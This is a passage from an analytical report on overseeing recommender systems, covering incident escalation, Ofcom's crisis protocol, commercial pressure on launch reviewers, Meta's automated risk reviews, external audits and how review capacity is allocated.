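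A milder measure is to cap how often the service recommends a flagged video. Suppose the cap is 2,000 recommendations an hour until a person has judged the video, and every recommendation produces one view. The doubling video then reaches 12,000 views after six hours instead of 64,000. Most flagged videos never come near the cap, so their creators lose nothing.

Published measurements of such limits are scarce. In April 2020 WhatsApp stopped people from forwarding a much-forwarded message to more than one chat at a time, and soon afterwards reported a 70% fall in such messages. But WhatsApp did not measure how many of the messages were harmful, and users were spreading them rather than a recommender system.

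### Staged release and rollback

When a change to the system causes the problem, it is best to catch it before most users have the new version. In a staged release, engineers give a new model to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then half, and check for harm at each stage. If they find harm, they can roll back the change by restoring the earlier version.

Suppose a faulty model would double the share of views that go to violating videos from 0.1% to 0.2%. On the invented service, it would add 1 million violating views a day if released to everyone, but only 10,000 at the 1% stage. To confirm the rise, staff would have to label about 23,500 randomly sampled views in each group, but user reports give a faster signal. If users normally report 2 recommendations in 100,000, the 1% group produces about 50 reports in six hours, and a jump to 100 would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

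A staged release with a six-hour check can catch a sudden rise in violent videos. But few people report the thirtieth sad video in a row, and a six-hour check won't detect harm that builds up over months, so a service still needs holdout groups to measure slow effects. A staged release also misses a fault that has no effect until a later change triggers it.

Rollback needs preparation because the older model may depend on data that the service no longer collects, or on filtering rules that engineers have since rewritten. Staff should store the model, weights and rules together, and practise restoring them. Restoring the model doesn't remove the clicks and labels that the faulty version generated, so engineers should mark that period in the logs and keep it out of training. Otherwise, a short fault could compound as later models are trained on its data.

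### Facebook's ranking fault, 2021–2022

The Verge reported on 31 March 2022 that Facebook engineers had identified what an internal report called a "massive ranking failure". In October 2021 they noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. Facebook's system was supposed to demote posts from accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly found to share false information, but views of those posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The fault also affected the demotion of probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The internal report estimated that the fault had exposed up to half of all News Feed views to possible "integrity risks".

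The engineers could not find the cause at first. The surge faded after a few weeks and then returned several times, until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022, about five months after they first noticed the surge. The fault dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect before October 2021. Meta confirmed that it had detected inconsistencies in demotion five times and said that the fault had no meaningful long-term effect on its metrics.

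Monitoring worked, at least from October, and Facebook classed the problem as a severe incident, but diagnosis clearly failed. Undoing the latest release would probably not have helped, because the faulty code was more than two years old. A service in this position needs a way to limit harm before anyone understands the cause, such as a separate filter that keeps posts already marked for demotion out of recommendations, whatever their ranking score. It is unclear from The Verge's account whether Facebook had such a filter or considered using one.

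### Violent videos in Instagram Reels, February 2025

On 26 February 2025 Instagram users complained on other social networks that Reels, Instagram's feed of short videos, was full of violence. CNBC's reporters looked that night and found videos that appeared to show dead bodies, severe injuries and assaults. Some users said they were getting such videos even with Instagram's sensitive-content filter at its strictest setting. The next day Meta apologised and said it had fixed an error that had caused the recommendations.

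Meta therefore took about a day from the public complaints to fix the error, far less than the five months at Facebook. It did not explain the error or publish when it began, when staff first noticed it, or how many people it affected. The error may have lasted considerably longer than a day.

CNBC noted that the videos it saw carried a "sensitive content" label. If that was typical, classifiers or reviewers had flagged the videos, and the failure was in the step that should have excluded labeled videos from recommendations. This kind of fault is unusually easy to detect, because software can count how often labeled videos are recommended and alert someone when the number jumps. Either Meta had no such alarm, or it responded too slowly to fix the problem before users noticed. Its short statement is consistent with both.

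### Ofcom's crisis protocol

Regulators have begun to require parts of an escalation path. In 2025, following the riots after the Southport murders of 2024, the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, proposed additions to its codes of practice under the Online Safety Act. It decided on one group of additions early, in its *Crisis response protocol* (2026), published on 9 June.

The measures define a crisis as an extraordinary situation that seriously threatens public safety in the UK and is highly likely to result from, or cause, a significant increase in certain illegal content or content harmful to children. This content includes terrorism, hate, threats and violent content. Large services at medium risk of these harms, and services of any size at high risk, should have a written protocol. It should name the indicators the company will watch, such as police information, news reports or a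 rise in complaints, and a response team that includes people senior enough to make quick decisions. Once the company determines a crisis is under way or likely, it should deploy the team as soon as reasonably practicable. Large services should also open a dedicated channel for the police.

When the crisis ends, or after 90 days if that comes first, the company should record its key decisions and assess whether the protocol is still suitable. Ofcom can ask for this analysis, but the company does not have to publish it.

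Several civil society groups and companies told Ofcom that its definition of a crisis was too narrow. They wanted it to cover pandemics and environmental disasters, and some wanted it to cover misinformation and search services. Ofcom replied that its codes can address these only where they involve illegal content or content harmful to children, and that it had little evidence that search services spread such material as quickly. It left out fraud and suicide content because those harms are persistent and need routine measures. Five respondents opposed the crisis measures outright, but Ofcom said nobody had supplied evidence against its view of their benefits. Ofcom based that view largely on reasoning about coordination and signs that some companies already work this way, rather than on measured reductions in harm.

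The protocol covers what triggers a response, who is responsible for it and how it is reviewed later. It leaves the thresholds to each company, sets no deadline in hours and does not specify what happens by default if nobody responds to an alarm. Its examples of action include adding moderators, clarifying guidance and searching for harmful posts, but not slowing recommendations or restoring an earlier model. The list is not exhaustive, so a company could add these measures, but one that follows the examples closely might treat a fault in its ranking as a shortage of reviewers.

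The codes are not strictly mandatory. According to the UK government's explanatory memorandum, a company that follows all the relevant measures counts as compliant, but companies may choose other measures if they can show these are equally effective. In *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, the law firm Reed Smith advised services covered by the crisis measures to have a protocol in place before 2 November 2026.

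### The proposal to hold back possibly illegal content

DIGIT reported that, under another of the 2025 proposals, platforms should not recommend material with signs that it might be illegal "unless and until it has been reviewed". WiredGov's *Ofcom sets out additional safety measures under the OSA regime* lists this proposal alongside a plan for alerts about livestreams that users report for imminent physical harm.

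In June 2026 Ofcom deferred its decision on this proposal. It submitted a wider package of draft amendments to the government on 16 November. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) lists four amended codes and a new one on proactive technology, but not the individual measures. The summary of Ofcom's announcement, *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026), covers child sexual abuse material. Neither summary shows whether the rule on recommendations survived, or in what form, so the 2025 wording indicates what Ofcom wanted, but not yet what services must do. Draft amendments go before Parliament for 40 days and, under the procedure in Ofcom's *Draft amendments No 2 to the Illegal Content Codes of Practice*, take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues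 them, so the November package cannot apply before 2027.

The main difficulty with the proposal is deciding what counts as an "indicator". If one user report counts, a service might have to delay far more than 19 harmless videos for each illegal one. If only a high classifier score counts, the delay affects fewer people, but the service misses new kinds of illegal content. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, Smith (2026) records a broader complaint from critics that the Act has over-removal of users' posts built into it. Holding a post back is gentler than removing it, since the post stays on the service, but a small creator who depends on recommendations may notice little difference. A workable version would give the reviewer a deadline and have the service publish how many held items turned out to be legal.

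### What X's deadlines did and did not achieve

X, formerly Twitter, provides some evidence on deadlines. In December 2025, Ofcom (2026) began checking how the biggest social media companies handle reports of illegal hate and terrorist content. In May 2026, X publicly committed to reviewing such reports within 24 hours on average and assessing 85% of the material within 48 hours, according to Boston 25 News' *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down*.

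X sent Ofcom its first quarterly report in October. According to Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X*, the figures met both targets and suggested that X was responding faster than in evidence from earlier in the year. X produced the figures itself, and Ofcom intends to check them with its own tests. Ofcom still doubted that X's tools removed illegal content effectively. Punto Informatico adds that the same content seems to reappear on the platform, and that feedback on X's promise to keep working with outside experts was mixed.

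Six days after Ofcom published its update, its chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs that X was an early example of a company that had changed its behaviour (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). That seems fair on speed, although nobody can tell how much X would have improved without the commitments. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom's investigation has moved on to whether X met its legal duties on illegal content and complaints.

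X could meet both targets and still leave many reports waiting for days. Suppose it receives 10,000 reports and reviews 8,500 of them after 8 hours each and the other 1,500 after 110 hours. The average is (0.85 × 8) + (0.15 × 110) = 23.3 hours, and 85% are reviewed within 48 hours, so X meets both targets. Yet 1,500 reports waited more than four and a half days, and these could be the hardest or most dangerous ones. A limit on review time for the slowest 1% of reports, and a much shorter deadline for posts that are spreading fast, would fix most of this problem.

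A review deadline also doesn't measure what happens afterwards. If staff remove a video in ten hours and somebody uploads it again the next day, the deadline starts over. A better measure would count the views that all copies receive from the first report until the last copy is gone. Companies have resisted giving regulators such figures. Meta, TikTok and X went to court to challenge Ofcom's demands for moderation data, including how many users had been exposed to harmful content, and lost in October 2026 (The Straits Times, *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety*, 2026).

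### Alarms that people stop answering

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to ignore alarms after many false ones. It is a danger for pattern escalation because software monitors so many groups of videos at once that some will always look unusual.

Suppose the invented service tracks successful appeals for 1,000 phrases, and each phrase normally has four a day, with random variation. A real fault triples the number for one phrase. The alarm sounds when the day's total reaches a threshold.

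| Threshold | False alarms a month | Chance of catching the fault on a given day | Average days to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 appeals | 244 | 76% | 1.3 |
| 13 appeals | 8 | 42% | 2.4 |

With the lower threshold, an incident lead would get eight false alarms a day and would probably start closing them unread. Raising the threshold by three appeals removes nearly all the false alarms but delays detection by about a day. For most phrases, that is worth the delay. For phrases linked to threats or suicide, the service could keep the lower threshold and require a second signal, such as a rise in user reports, before waking anyone.

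Staff should also record what followed each alarm. An alarm that sounded 60 times in a quarter and never led to action needs a new threshold or should be removed. The record also has to include faults that no alarm caught, because false alarms can be reduced just by switching alarms off.

### Drills

A written escalation procedure can fail for mundane reasons, such as when the person on call lacks permission to restore the model or the listed phone number belongs to someone who has left the company.

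A drill reveals such gaps with little effort. Engineers can introduce a fault into a test copy of the feed, for example by making the filter ignore the "sensitive" label, and let the ordinary alarms run without telling the team on call. They then time each step. Suppose the alarm takes 10 minutes, the first answer 20, gathering the evidence 60, the decision 120 and the rollback 30, or four hours in total. Faster rollback software could save at most half an hour, while letting the incident lead decide alone might save nearly two hours. Some drills should take place at night or during a holiday, and at least one should leave the first call unanswered to test whether the alert reaches the deputy.

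### Checking that the fix lasted

Ofcom suggests that a post-crisis analysis might include a log of decisions, with their reasons, timing and responsible teams, and an assessment of whether the chosen indicators gave enough warning. The same record is useful after a ranking fault. It should also include a test that recreates the conditions that caused the fault, so that engineers can check every later model against them.

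Facebook's surge subsided without a repair and then came back, so a return to normal is weak evidence that a fault has gone. Meta's five occasions in about five months amount to roughly one a month. If flare-ups arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a quiet period with the fault still present is:

chance of no flare-up in t months = e^(−t)

Even if nobody has fixed anything, there is a 61% chance of seeing no surge for two weeks. That chance falls to 5% only after three months. While the cause is unknown, the only evidence of a fix is the continued absence of surges. Once engineers have found the cause, they can switch the suspected fault on and off in a test copy, check whether the surge starts and stops with it, and close the incident much sooner.

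## Commercial pressure and the independence of oversight

The company that earns money from a ranking model also employs the people who oversee it: the incident leads who can restore an earlier model, the reviewers who approve launches and the analysts who measure harm. It can weaken their judgement without asking them to overlook anything, because it also decides who sets deadlines, who controls the data and whose opinion counts in promotions.

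### How pressure builds up without an order

When engineers change a ranking model, they know within days whether people are watching more, but they may need months to learn whether teenagers are sleeping less or getting stuck on sad videos. At the launch meeting, they therefore have a precise number for the benefit but may have only one person's concern as evidence of harm.

The product team is usually responsible for the launch date and has promised its managers a release, so a reviewer who asks for two more weeks becomes the cause of the delay. That reviewer often depends on the same team for data, engineers' time to run extra tests, and sometimes budget. If the team's leaders have a say in promotions, a reputation for delaying launches can hurt the reviewer's chances of being promoted.

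Colleagues also notice a reviewer's cautious mistakes more than careless ones. Suppose a reviewer blocks ten launches in a year, four of which would have done harm. Nobody sees those four harms, because the launches didn't happen, but product managers can point to ten delays. If the reviewer approves all ten, nobody complains until the harm appears, perhaps a year later, when it is hard to trace to one launch. As a result, even a conscientious reviewer may learn to raise only objections that are sure to succeed.

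### A launch decision with and without a guardrail

A guardrail metric measures a harm and has a limit, fixed in advance, that no change may cross, however much it improves other metrics. Suppose engineers at the hypothetical video service test a new ranking model that raises watch time by 0.5% and views of rule-breaking videos by 3%. People watch each recommended video for 30 seconds on average. Adverts bring in $2 million a day, and this revenue is proportional to watch time. Of the service's billion daily views, 0.1% go to rule-breaking videos.

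| | Current model, per day | Effect of the new model, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Watch time | 8.3 million hours | +41,700 hours |
| Advertising income | $2 million | +$10,000 |
| Views of violating videos | 1 million | +30,000 |

Without a guardrail, the team launches any model that raises watch time, including this one. A reviewer who objects to the harmful views then has to negotiate with the product manager, who can reply that 99.9% of views still go to acceptable videos and that the change is worth $3.65 million a year. The service would earn 33 cents for each extra harmful view, and nobody has agreed whether that is too little.

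Suppose instead that the service decided in January that no launch may raise harmful views by more than 1%. The new model exceeds that limit, so the team can look for the source of the extra harmful views, perhaps a higher weight on shares, and test a version without it. The reviewer only has to report the result and doesn't have to win an argument with colleagues who need the launch.

Measuring the harm is much harder than measuring the gain. If the standard deviation of daily watch time across users is about equal to the mean, a one-day test needs about 630,000 users in each group, or 6% of the service's 11 million users, to detect a 0.5% rise. Detecting a rise in harmful views from 0.100% to 0.103% of all views would require labels on about 17.7 million views in each group, which would take all 400 reviewers 245 days. Software would have to do most of the labelling, while people checked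 a sample.

The service must therefore decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the first week's estimate is a 3% rise in harm, with a margin of 4 points, so the true effect could be between a 1% fall and a 7% rise. A rule that blocks only statistically significant harm would let the model through. A rule that requires the whole range to be below 1% would stop it, but with a margin this wide, it would also stop about 93% of changes that have no effect on harm. A sensible compromise is to keep the model on a small share of users until the margin narrows.

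Small increases also accumulate. After 20 launches like this one, watch time would be 10% higher and harmful views 81% higher. Even if every launch stayed at the 1% limit, harmful views would rise by 22%. The service therefore also needs a yearly limit, which it can check against a holdout group that still uses last year's model. Someone outside the product team should set both limits, so that the team can't raise them after seeing its results.

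### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to value that time more.

The Wall Street Journal described the scoring in September 2021, using internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned five, and a significant comment earned 30, with adjustments for how close the two people were. Before those adjustments, a holiday photo with 100 likes and two long comments would score 160, while a post that provoked an argument, with 20 likes, ten angry reactions and 15 long comments, would score 520.

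Facebook's researchers later warned that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had become more negative because negative posts now did better. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had grown from half to 80%. According to the documents, a less public reason for the change was that people had been commenting and posting less.

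In 2020, Facebook staff proposed removing a boost for posts that the model predicted would be passed along in chains of reshares. Facebook had already removed the boost for some political and health content. According to an internal account of a meeting, Zuckerberg did not want to remove it more widely if doing so would materially reduce meaningful social interactions. Facebook was in effect using a guardrail in reverse, by limiting how much a safety measure could reduce engagement.

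Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that divisions in some countries had been growing for decades. Zuckerberg wrote in October 2021 that the company had made the change knowing people would spend less time on Facebook, and argued that a company that put profit first would not do that. He also called it illogical to think Facebook pushed anger for profit, since advertisers don't want their ads beside angry posts.

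The reply is fair on divisions in society, because party staff describing their own tactics cannot establish how the feed affected voters. It is weaker on the product decisions, because a company can begin with a sincere aim, choose a proxy metric for it, and then protect that metric after its own researchers find that it rewards the wrong posts.

### Automating launch review at Meta

*Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, human assessors had to approve a change, including important updates to the company's algorithms, before it could reach billions of users. They considered whether the change might violate privacy, harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content.

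Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system. The decision lists risks and requirements, and the team itself confirms before launch that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, including those with new risks, but no longer by default. The Information's *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams’ Sway Over Product Releases* adds that privacy teams would have less authority to delay launches and that product teams would have the final say on acceptable privacy risks.

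Meta executives complained that reviews had slowed launches. The company said that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. However, the documents that Allyn and Bond saw showed that Meta was considering automation for sensitive areas, including risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. Meta's Irish headquarters would still make decisions on products and user data in the EU.

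Some automation may be justified. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told Allyn and Bond that automated checks could reduce duplicated effort, though she wanted people to review them. Slow reviews also delay safety features, which go through the same process. If software handles routine changes, such as to a button's colour, assessors have more time for changes to ranking weights.

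The larger problem is that the AI system assesses the product team's own description of its project. A team that hasn't noticed a risk won't mention it, and a team in a hurry has little reason to look. Meta evaluates product teams on how quickly they launch. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that the company does not primarily evaluate product managers and engineers on privacy, and said that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks.

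Audits may miss many of the risks that teams do not report. Suppose a company automates 900 reviews a year, and 2% of the changes carry a serious unreported risk. If people audit one decision in 20, they will check 45 and have about a 40% chance of finding none of the 18 risky changes. It would be better to audit every change to ranking and only a few of the rest.

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in the organisation that carried out these reviews. Michel Protti, the executive in charge, told staff that more consistent, automated processes had reduced the need for some roles. Meta replaced content reviewers with language models mostly after these cuts. It may have been right that automation made routine reviews more reliable, but Meta itself designed the automated process, judged its results and saved money on salaries.

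### What the 2026 trials added

A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in March 2026, in a case about the addictive design of their services. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that a day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety and failing to protect young users from predators. A judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July.

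Several states' federal lawsuit against Meta went to trial in Oakland in August. The trial ended in its second week when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, about a month of its 2025 revenue, to settle claims by 47 states (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Zuckerberg had not yet testified, so jurors in that case never heard his account of what executives knew.

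Much of the public evidence on internal warnings comes from court filings, which contain one side's allegations. Massachusetts alleged in 2023 that Zuckerberg had rejected a proposal, supported by other executives, to ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. In a filing that became public in November 2025, US school districts alleged that Meta had abandoned a study after people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed.

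Former staff have also spoken under oath. Arturo Béjar, a former senior engineer at Facebook, told the US Senate in 2023 that in 2021 he had emailed executives survey figures on how often teenagers received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) names him among the key witnesses in Oakland. According to Newsday (2026), Meta's lawyers in New Mexico said the company discloses risks and works to remove harmful material, but that some gets through. In Oakland, the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, defended its record.

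Béjar's evidence supports the claim that at least some warnings reached senior people at Meta. It does not show how often a warning changed a launch. Estimating that would require the cases where executives listened, which lawyers for the states had little reason to present, as well as those where they did not.

### An experiment on people who oversee AI advice

In the European Commission experiment mentioned earlier, hiring and banking professionals had lapses in their oversight. Kennedy and colleagues attribute these lapses mainly to the professionals' wish to comply with their organisation's goals. The report by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which ran the experiment, supports a weaker claim.

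In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 personnel staff and bankers in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The personnel staff were hiring people to add up numbers, and the bankers were lending money. The applicants were 528 real people who had already done the sums and decided how much of a loan to repay, so the participants could earn more by choosing well.

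About a third of the professionals got no AI advice. Another third got grades from a system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got grades from one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had.

Even when the grades most strongly favoured one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. That figure measures agreement with the AI, not accuracy. The discriminatory system still shifted their choices against women and Italians.

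Participants who got advice from the discriminatory system would have earned 8% to 9% more by following it every time. That gain may be inflated, because the researchers had trained the system on the same applicants. The result still shows that people don't always follow good advice, even when they would earn more by doing so.

Participants in the experiment weighed fairness against efficiency in a survey question, on a scale from 1 to 4, where 2.5 meant equal importance. The average was 2.7, slightly towards fairness. The experiment did not measure how far people put their employer first.

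The finding about employers comes from follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers. Some said they would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it matched their company's strategy, and one remarked that "a bank is there to make money, not to help people". *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same study, reports that participants saw their role as representing their employer and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. Thirteen interviews are enough to show that this attitude exists, but too few to show how common it is.

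These results apply only partly to feeds. Participants in the experiment had no launch date to meet and no manager, and they compared two people rather than two versions of a ranking model. The interviews are more relevant to launch review, because a reviewer who sees growth as the company's legitimate strategy may not feel that approving a risky change is giving in to pressure.

A company could test whether commercial pressure sways its launch reviewers by showing them all the same invented change and telling a random half that the quarter's growth target depends on it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the approval rate from 50% to 60%, it would need about 385 reviewers in each group, so several companies might have to run the test together.

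### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people blame a human who had limited control over an automated system (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to EPIC, a network of ethnographers in industry. A plausible example is the captain of the USS John McCain, whom the Navy charged after a confusing steering display contributed to a fatal collision.

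A launch reviewer could easily end up in the same position. Suppose the reviewer has 20 minutes for each change and sees only the team's questionnaire and the watch-time results. The reviewer approves a new model, which then fills some teenagers' feeds with dieting videos. The company announces that someone failed to follow procedure and retrains the reviewers. It doesn't change the deadlines or the weights, or add a guardrail, so the next reviewer is likely to make the same mistake. Replacing a reviewer is also cheaper than giving up a model that raises watch time.

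Kennedy and colleagues urge designers of recommender systems to examine the role they expect people to play, so that those people do not become moral crumple zones, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. One practical step is to record what each reviewer saw, how long they had, and what they asked for but did not get. Investigators could then ask whether anyone with that information could have noticed the risk. The record should also make it harder for an executive who saw the harm figures and approved the launch anyway to blame "the system".

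### Whether user welfare and profit coincide in the long run

Executives often argue that they have no reason to harm users, because unhappy users leave. If that were true over a long enough period, a company focused on long-term profit would need little independent oversight. Several long experiments support part of this argument.

Henning Hohnhold and colleagues at Google reported in 2015 that people who saw more or worse adverts gradually learned to ignore them. Google halved the number of search adverts on mobile phones, expecting to earn more in the long run. On the music service Pandora, Jason Huang and colleagues gave almost 35 million listeners different numbers of adverts for 21 months. People who got more adverts listened less, and the effect was three times as large as a one-month test would have shown.

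Facebook's own data contain similar cases. Its analysts reported in 2022 that when they sent some users fewer notifications, visits fell at first but recovered over the following year and ended slightly higher. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that after Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active.

Other experiments found a conflict between reducing harmful content and keeping people on the platform. George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, and people spent less time on those platforms and saw fewer adverts. According to The New York Times, Facebook tested a model in 2020 that demoted posts users would consider "bad for the world". The model worked, but people opened Facebook less often, so the company adopted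 a weaker version.

Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song paid people to limit their phone use and estimated in 2022 that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. A company that earns more from adverts the longer people stay would lose money by helping them overcome those problems.

Differences in what makes people leave may help explain these conflicting results. Users annoyed by too many adverts and notifications can go elsewhere, but a compelling feed can keep people using it when they would rather stop. Harm can also fall on someone who never uses the service, such as the target of a hateful rumour, who cannot respond by leaving. The toxic-post and Facebook tests were too short to rule out a later recovery like the one with notifications, but a company that acts on short tests would never see such a recovery.

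A manager may also leave before a change's long-term losses appear. Suppose a change raises the invented service's income by $3.65 million a year for two years, then lowers it by $7.3 million a year as users give up. By the end of the third year, the losses have cancelled the gain. If bonuses depend on annual results, the manager who launched the change has collected two of them and may have moved to another team. Delaying part of the bonus until the yearly holdout results are available would reduce this problem, but only for harms that eventually cost the company money.

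### Safeguards inside the company

For any safeguard, it matters who pays for it, what information it has access to, and whether it can compel change. The table summarizes these three points for eight safeguards.

| Safeguard | Who pays | What it can see | Can it compel change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto over launches | The company | What the product team submits, unless staff have their own access | Yes, unless an executive overrules it |
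| Separate reporting line | The company | Whatever its staff can collect | Only through the board |
| Written reasons for overruling | The company, very little | One decision at a time | No |
| Protected disclosure | The employee, if protection fails | What the employee's job allowed | No, but a regulator or court may act |
| Yearly audit under the Digital Services Act | The platform | Relevant data, premises and staff's answers | No, but the European Commission may act |
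| Oversight Board | Meta, through a trust | Case files and Meta's answers | Only on individual cases |
| TikTok's US joint venture | Its owners | The US algorithm and user data | Yes |
| Auditor under the states' settlement | Probably Meta | "Expansive" information | Through the attorneys general |

A veto over launches is the strongest internal safeguard in theory, but the company can take it away. Meta's privacy teams, for example, lost their authority to delay products. A reviewer with a veto also needs direct access to the logs, because otherwise the product team decides which evidence the reviewer sees.

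A separate reporting line means reviewers' pay and promotion don't depend on the people whose launches they judge. The Digital Services Act requires this in part. The largest platforms must have a compliance function that is independent of their operations. The head of that function reports directly to the company's management body and can't be removed without its approval.

A 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission went further on privacy, requiring Facebook to create an independent board committee. Meta still reduced its privacy teams' authority six years later, so a protected board committee does not guarantee power for the people reviewing each launch. Zuckerberg also holds a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, which limits how far the board can resist him on anything the settlement doesn't cover.

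It takes little effort to require an executive who overrules a reviewer to state in writing the expected gain, the expected harm and when staff will check the result. If the service overrules 12 objections in a year and later measurements show harm in nine cases, the board has evidence about whose judgement to trust. But such records can end up in court, so lawyers may advise executives to write less or to stop studying harm altogether. A legal duty to assess risks, like the one behind the Commission's findings on TikTok, makes that response harder.

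Protected disclosure allows employees to take evidence to a regulator without losing their jobs. Haugen gave documents to US financial regulators and Congress, and without her the public might know very little about the 2018 ranking change. In 2024, the European Commission opened a confidential channel for reports about large platforms. But disclosure usually comes after the harm, and some employees still seem to feel poorly protected. Several sources for the 2025 report on Meta's launch reviews asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation.

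### Outside checks

Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. They must give auditors access to all relevant data and premises. Auditors must not have sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous year, and their fee may not depend on the result. If the opinion is not positive, the platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain what it will do instead.

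These rules reduce the conflict of interest, but the platform still chooses its auditor. The best evidence that this matters comes from pollution control. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally hired and paid their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some readings. The share of plants that auditors falsely reported as meeting the limit fell by 80%, and the plants then polluted less.

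The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging a feed. An auditor can check whether a platform followed its own method for limiting repetition, but there is no agreed limit on how many sad videos a feed should show. Paying auditors from a central fund and assigning them at random would still be sensible, and a levy on platforms could cover the cost.

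Meta's Oversight Board is more financially independent than most internal reviewers because Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust. Meta must follow the Board's decisions on individual cases unless doing so would break the law, but it only has to respond to the Board's wider recommendations. The Board cannot stop a launch or change a ranking weight.

Meta's Oversight Board has exposed commercial influence on content moderation. Kennedy and colleagues mention "analog privilege", the concentration of human oversight on high-value accounts. Meta's cross-check programme was a clear example. It gave posts by celebrities, politicians and business partners extra human review before removal. In 2021 the Board complained that Facebook had not been fully open with it about the programme. In 2022 it concluded that cross-check seemed designed more to satisfy business concerns than to protect human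 rights. Meta accepted many of the Board's recommendations in full or in part.

In January 2025, Meta ended its US fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hate speech. Three months later, Meta's Oversight Board said that the company had announced these changes hastily and had published nothing on whether it had first assessed their effect on human rights. The Board could ask Meta to make that assessment, but could not suspend the changes until Meta had done so.

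TikTok's US arrangement gives outsiders far more control. In January 2026 its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, transferred control of the US service to a joint venture to comply with a 2024 US law. Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX, an Emirati investment firm, each took 15%, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. The venture said it would decide moderation policy and would retrain and test the recommendation algorithm on US users' data, while Oracle would secure the algorithm.

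The new owners can therefore inspect the algorithm and change it, which no auditor can do. But the law aimed to prevent a foreign government from misusing Americans' data or influencing what they see. The change of ownership may reduce foreign influence, but the new owners are investors who benefit if the service grows, so it gives nobody a new reason to accept less watch time.

The proposed settlement between Meta and the US states puts more direct pressure on design. Ortutay lists a hard daily time limit for children, no notifications during school hours on weekdays, and limits on "like" counts. Meta must also bring in an independent auditor who, OPB reports, may communicate with the attorneys general. The auditor can therefore report to officials who do not depend on Meta's growth and could go back to court.

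These terms bind only Meta. In a statement quoted in PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, the company urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt similar measures. The request serves Meta's interests but is also reasonable, because a time limit protects teenagers less if they can reach it on Instagram and keep watching on another platform.

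## Comparing oversight designs on the same budget

Even reviewers who are free from commercial pressure have limited time. The 400 reviewers at the invented video service can do 144,000 one-minute reviews a day, and its managers have to decide how to allocate those reviews.

### Four ways to spend 144,000 reviews

Under advance review, the service shows each new video to a small audience, then holds back the ones it expects to spread most until a reviewer has judged them. Under flag review, videos stay in recommendations until a user report or a classifier sends them to a reviewer. Moderation practitioners interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) complained that the industry relies too much on this kind of late intervention.

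In the sampling design, reviewers spend half their time checking 72,000 randomly selected views and half reviewing 7,200 whole sessions for ten minutes each. Staff then use the results to change ranking weights, filters and rules. The mixture combines all three approaches.

Advance review is attractive because a few videos get most of the views. Suppose the 100,000 uploads expected to spread most, 5% of the total, get 90% of views. Judging the next 36,600 would cover perhaps another 2% of views. The mixture therefore limits advance review to the first 100,000 and divides the other 44,000 reviews as follows.

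| Use | One-minute reviews per day |
|---|---|
| Second checks on videos flagged in advance review | 5,400 |
| Appeals (2,600 at five minutes each) | 13,000 |
| Reported or flagged videos outside the top 5%, with 7,200 reviews reserved for small languages and severe threats | 13,300 |
| Random audit sample | 1,500 |
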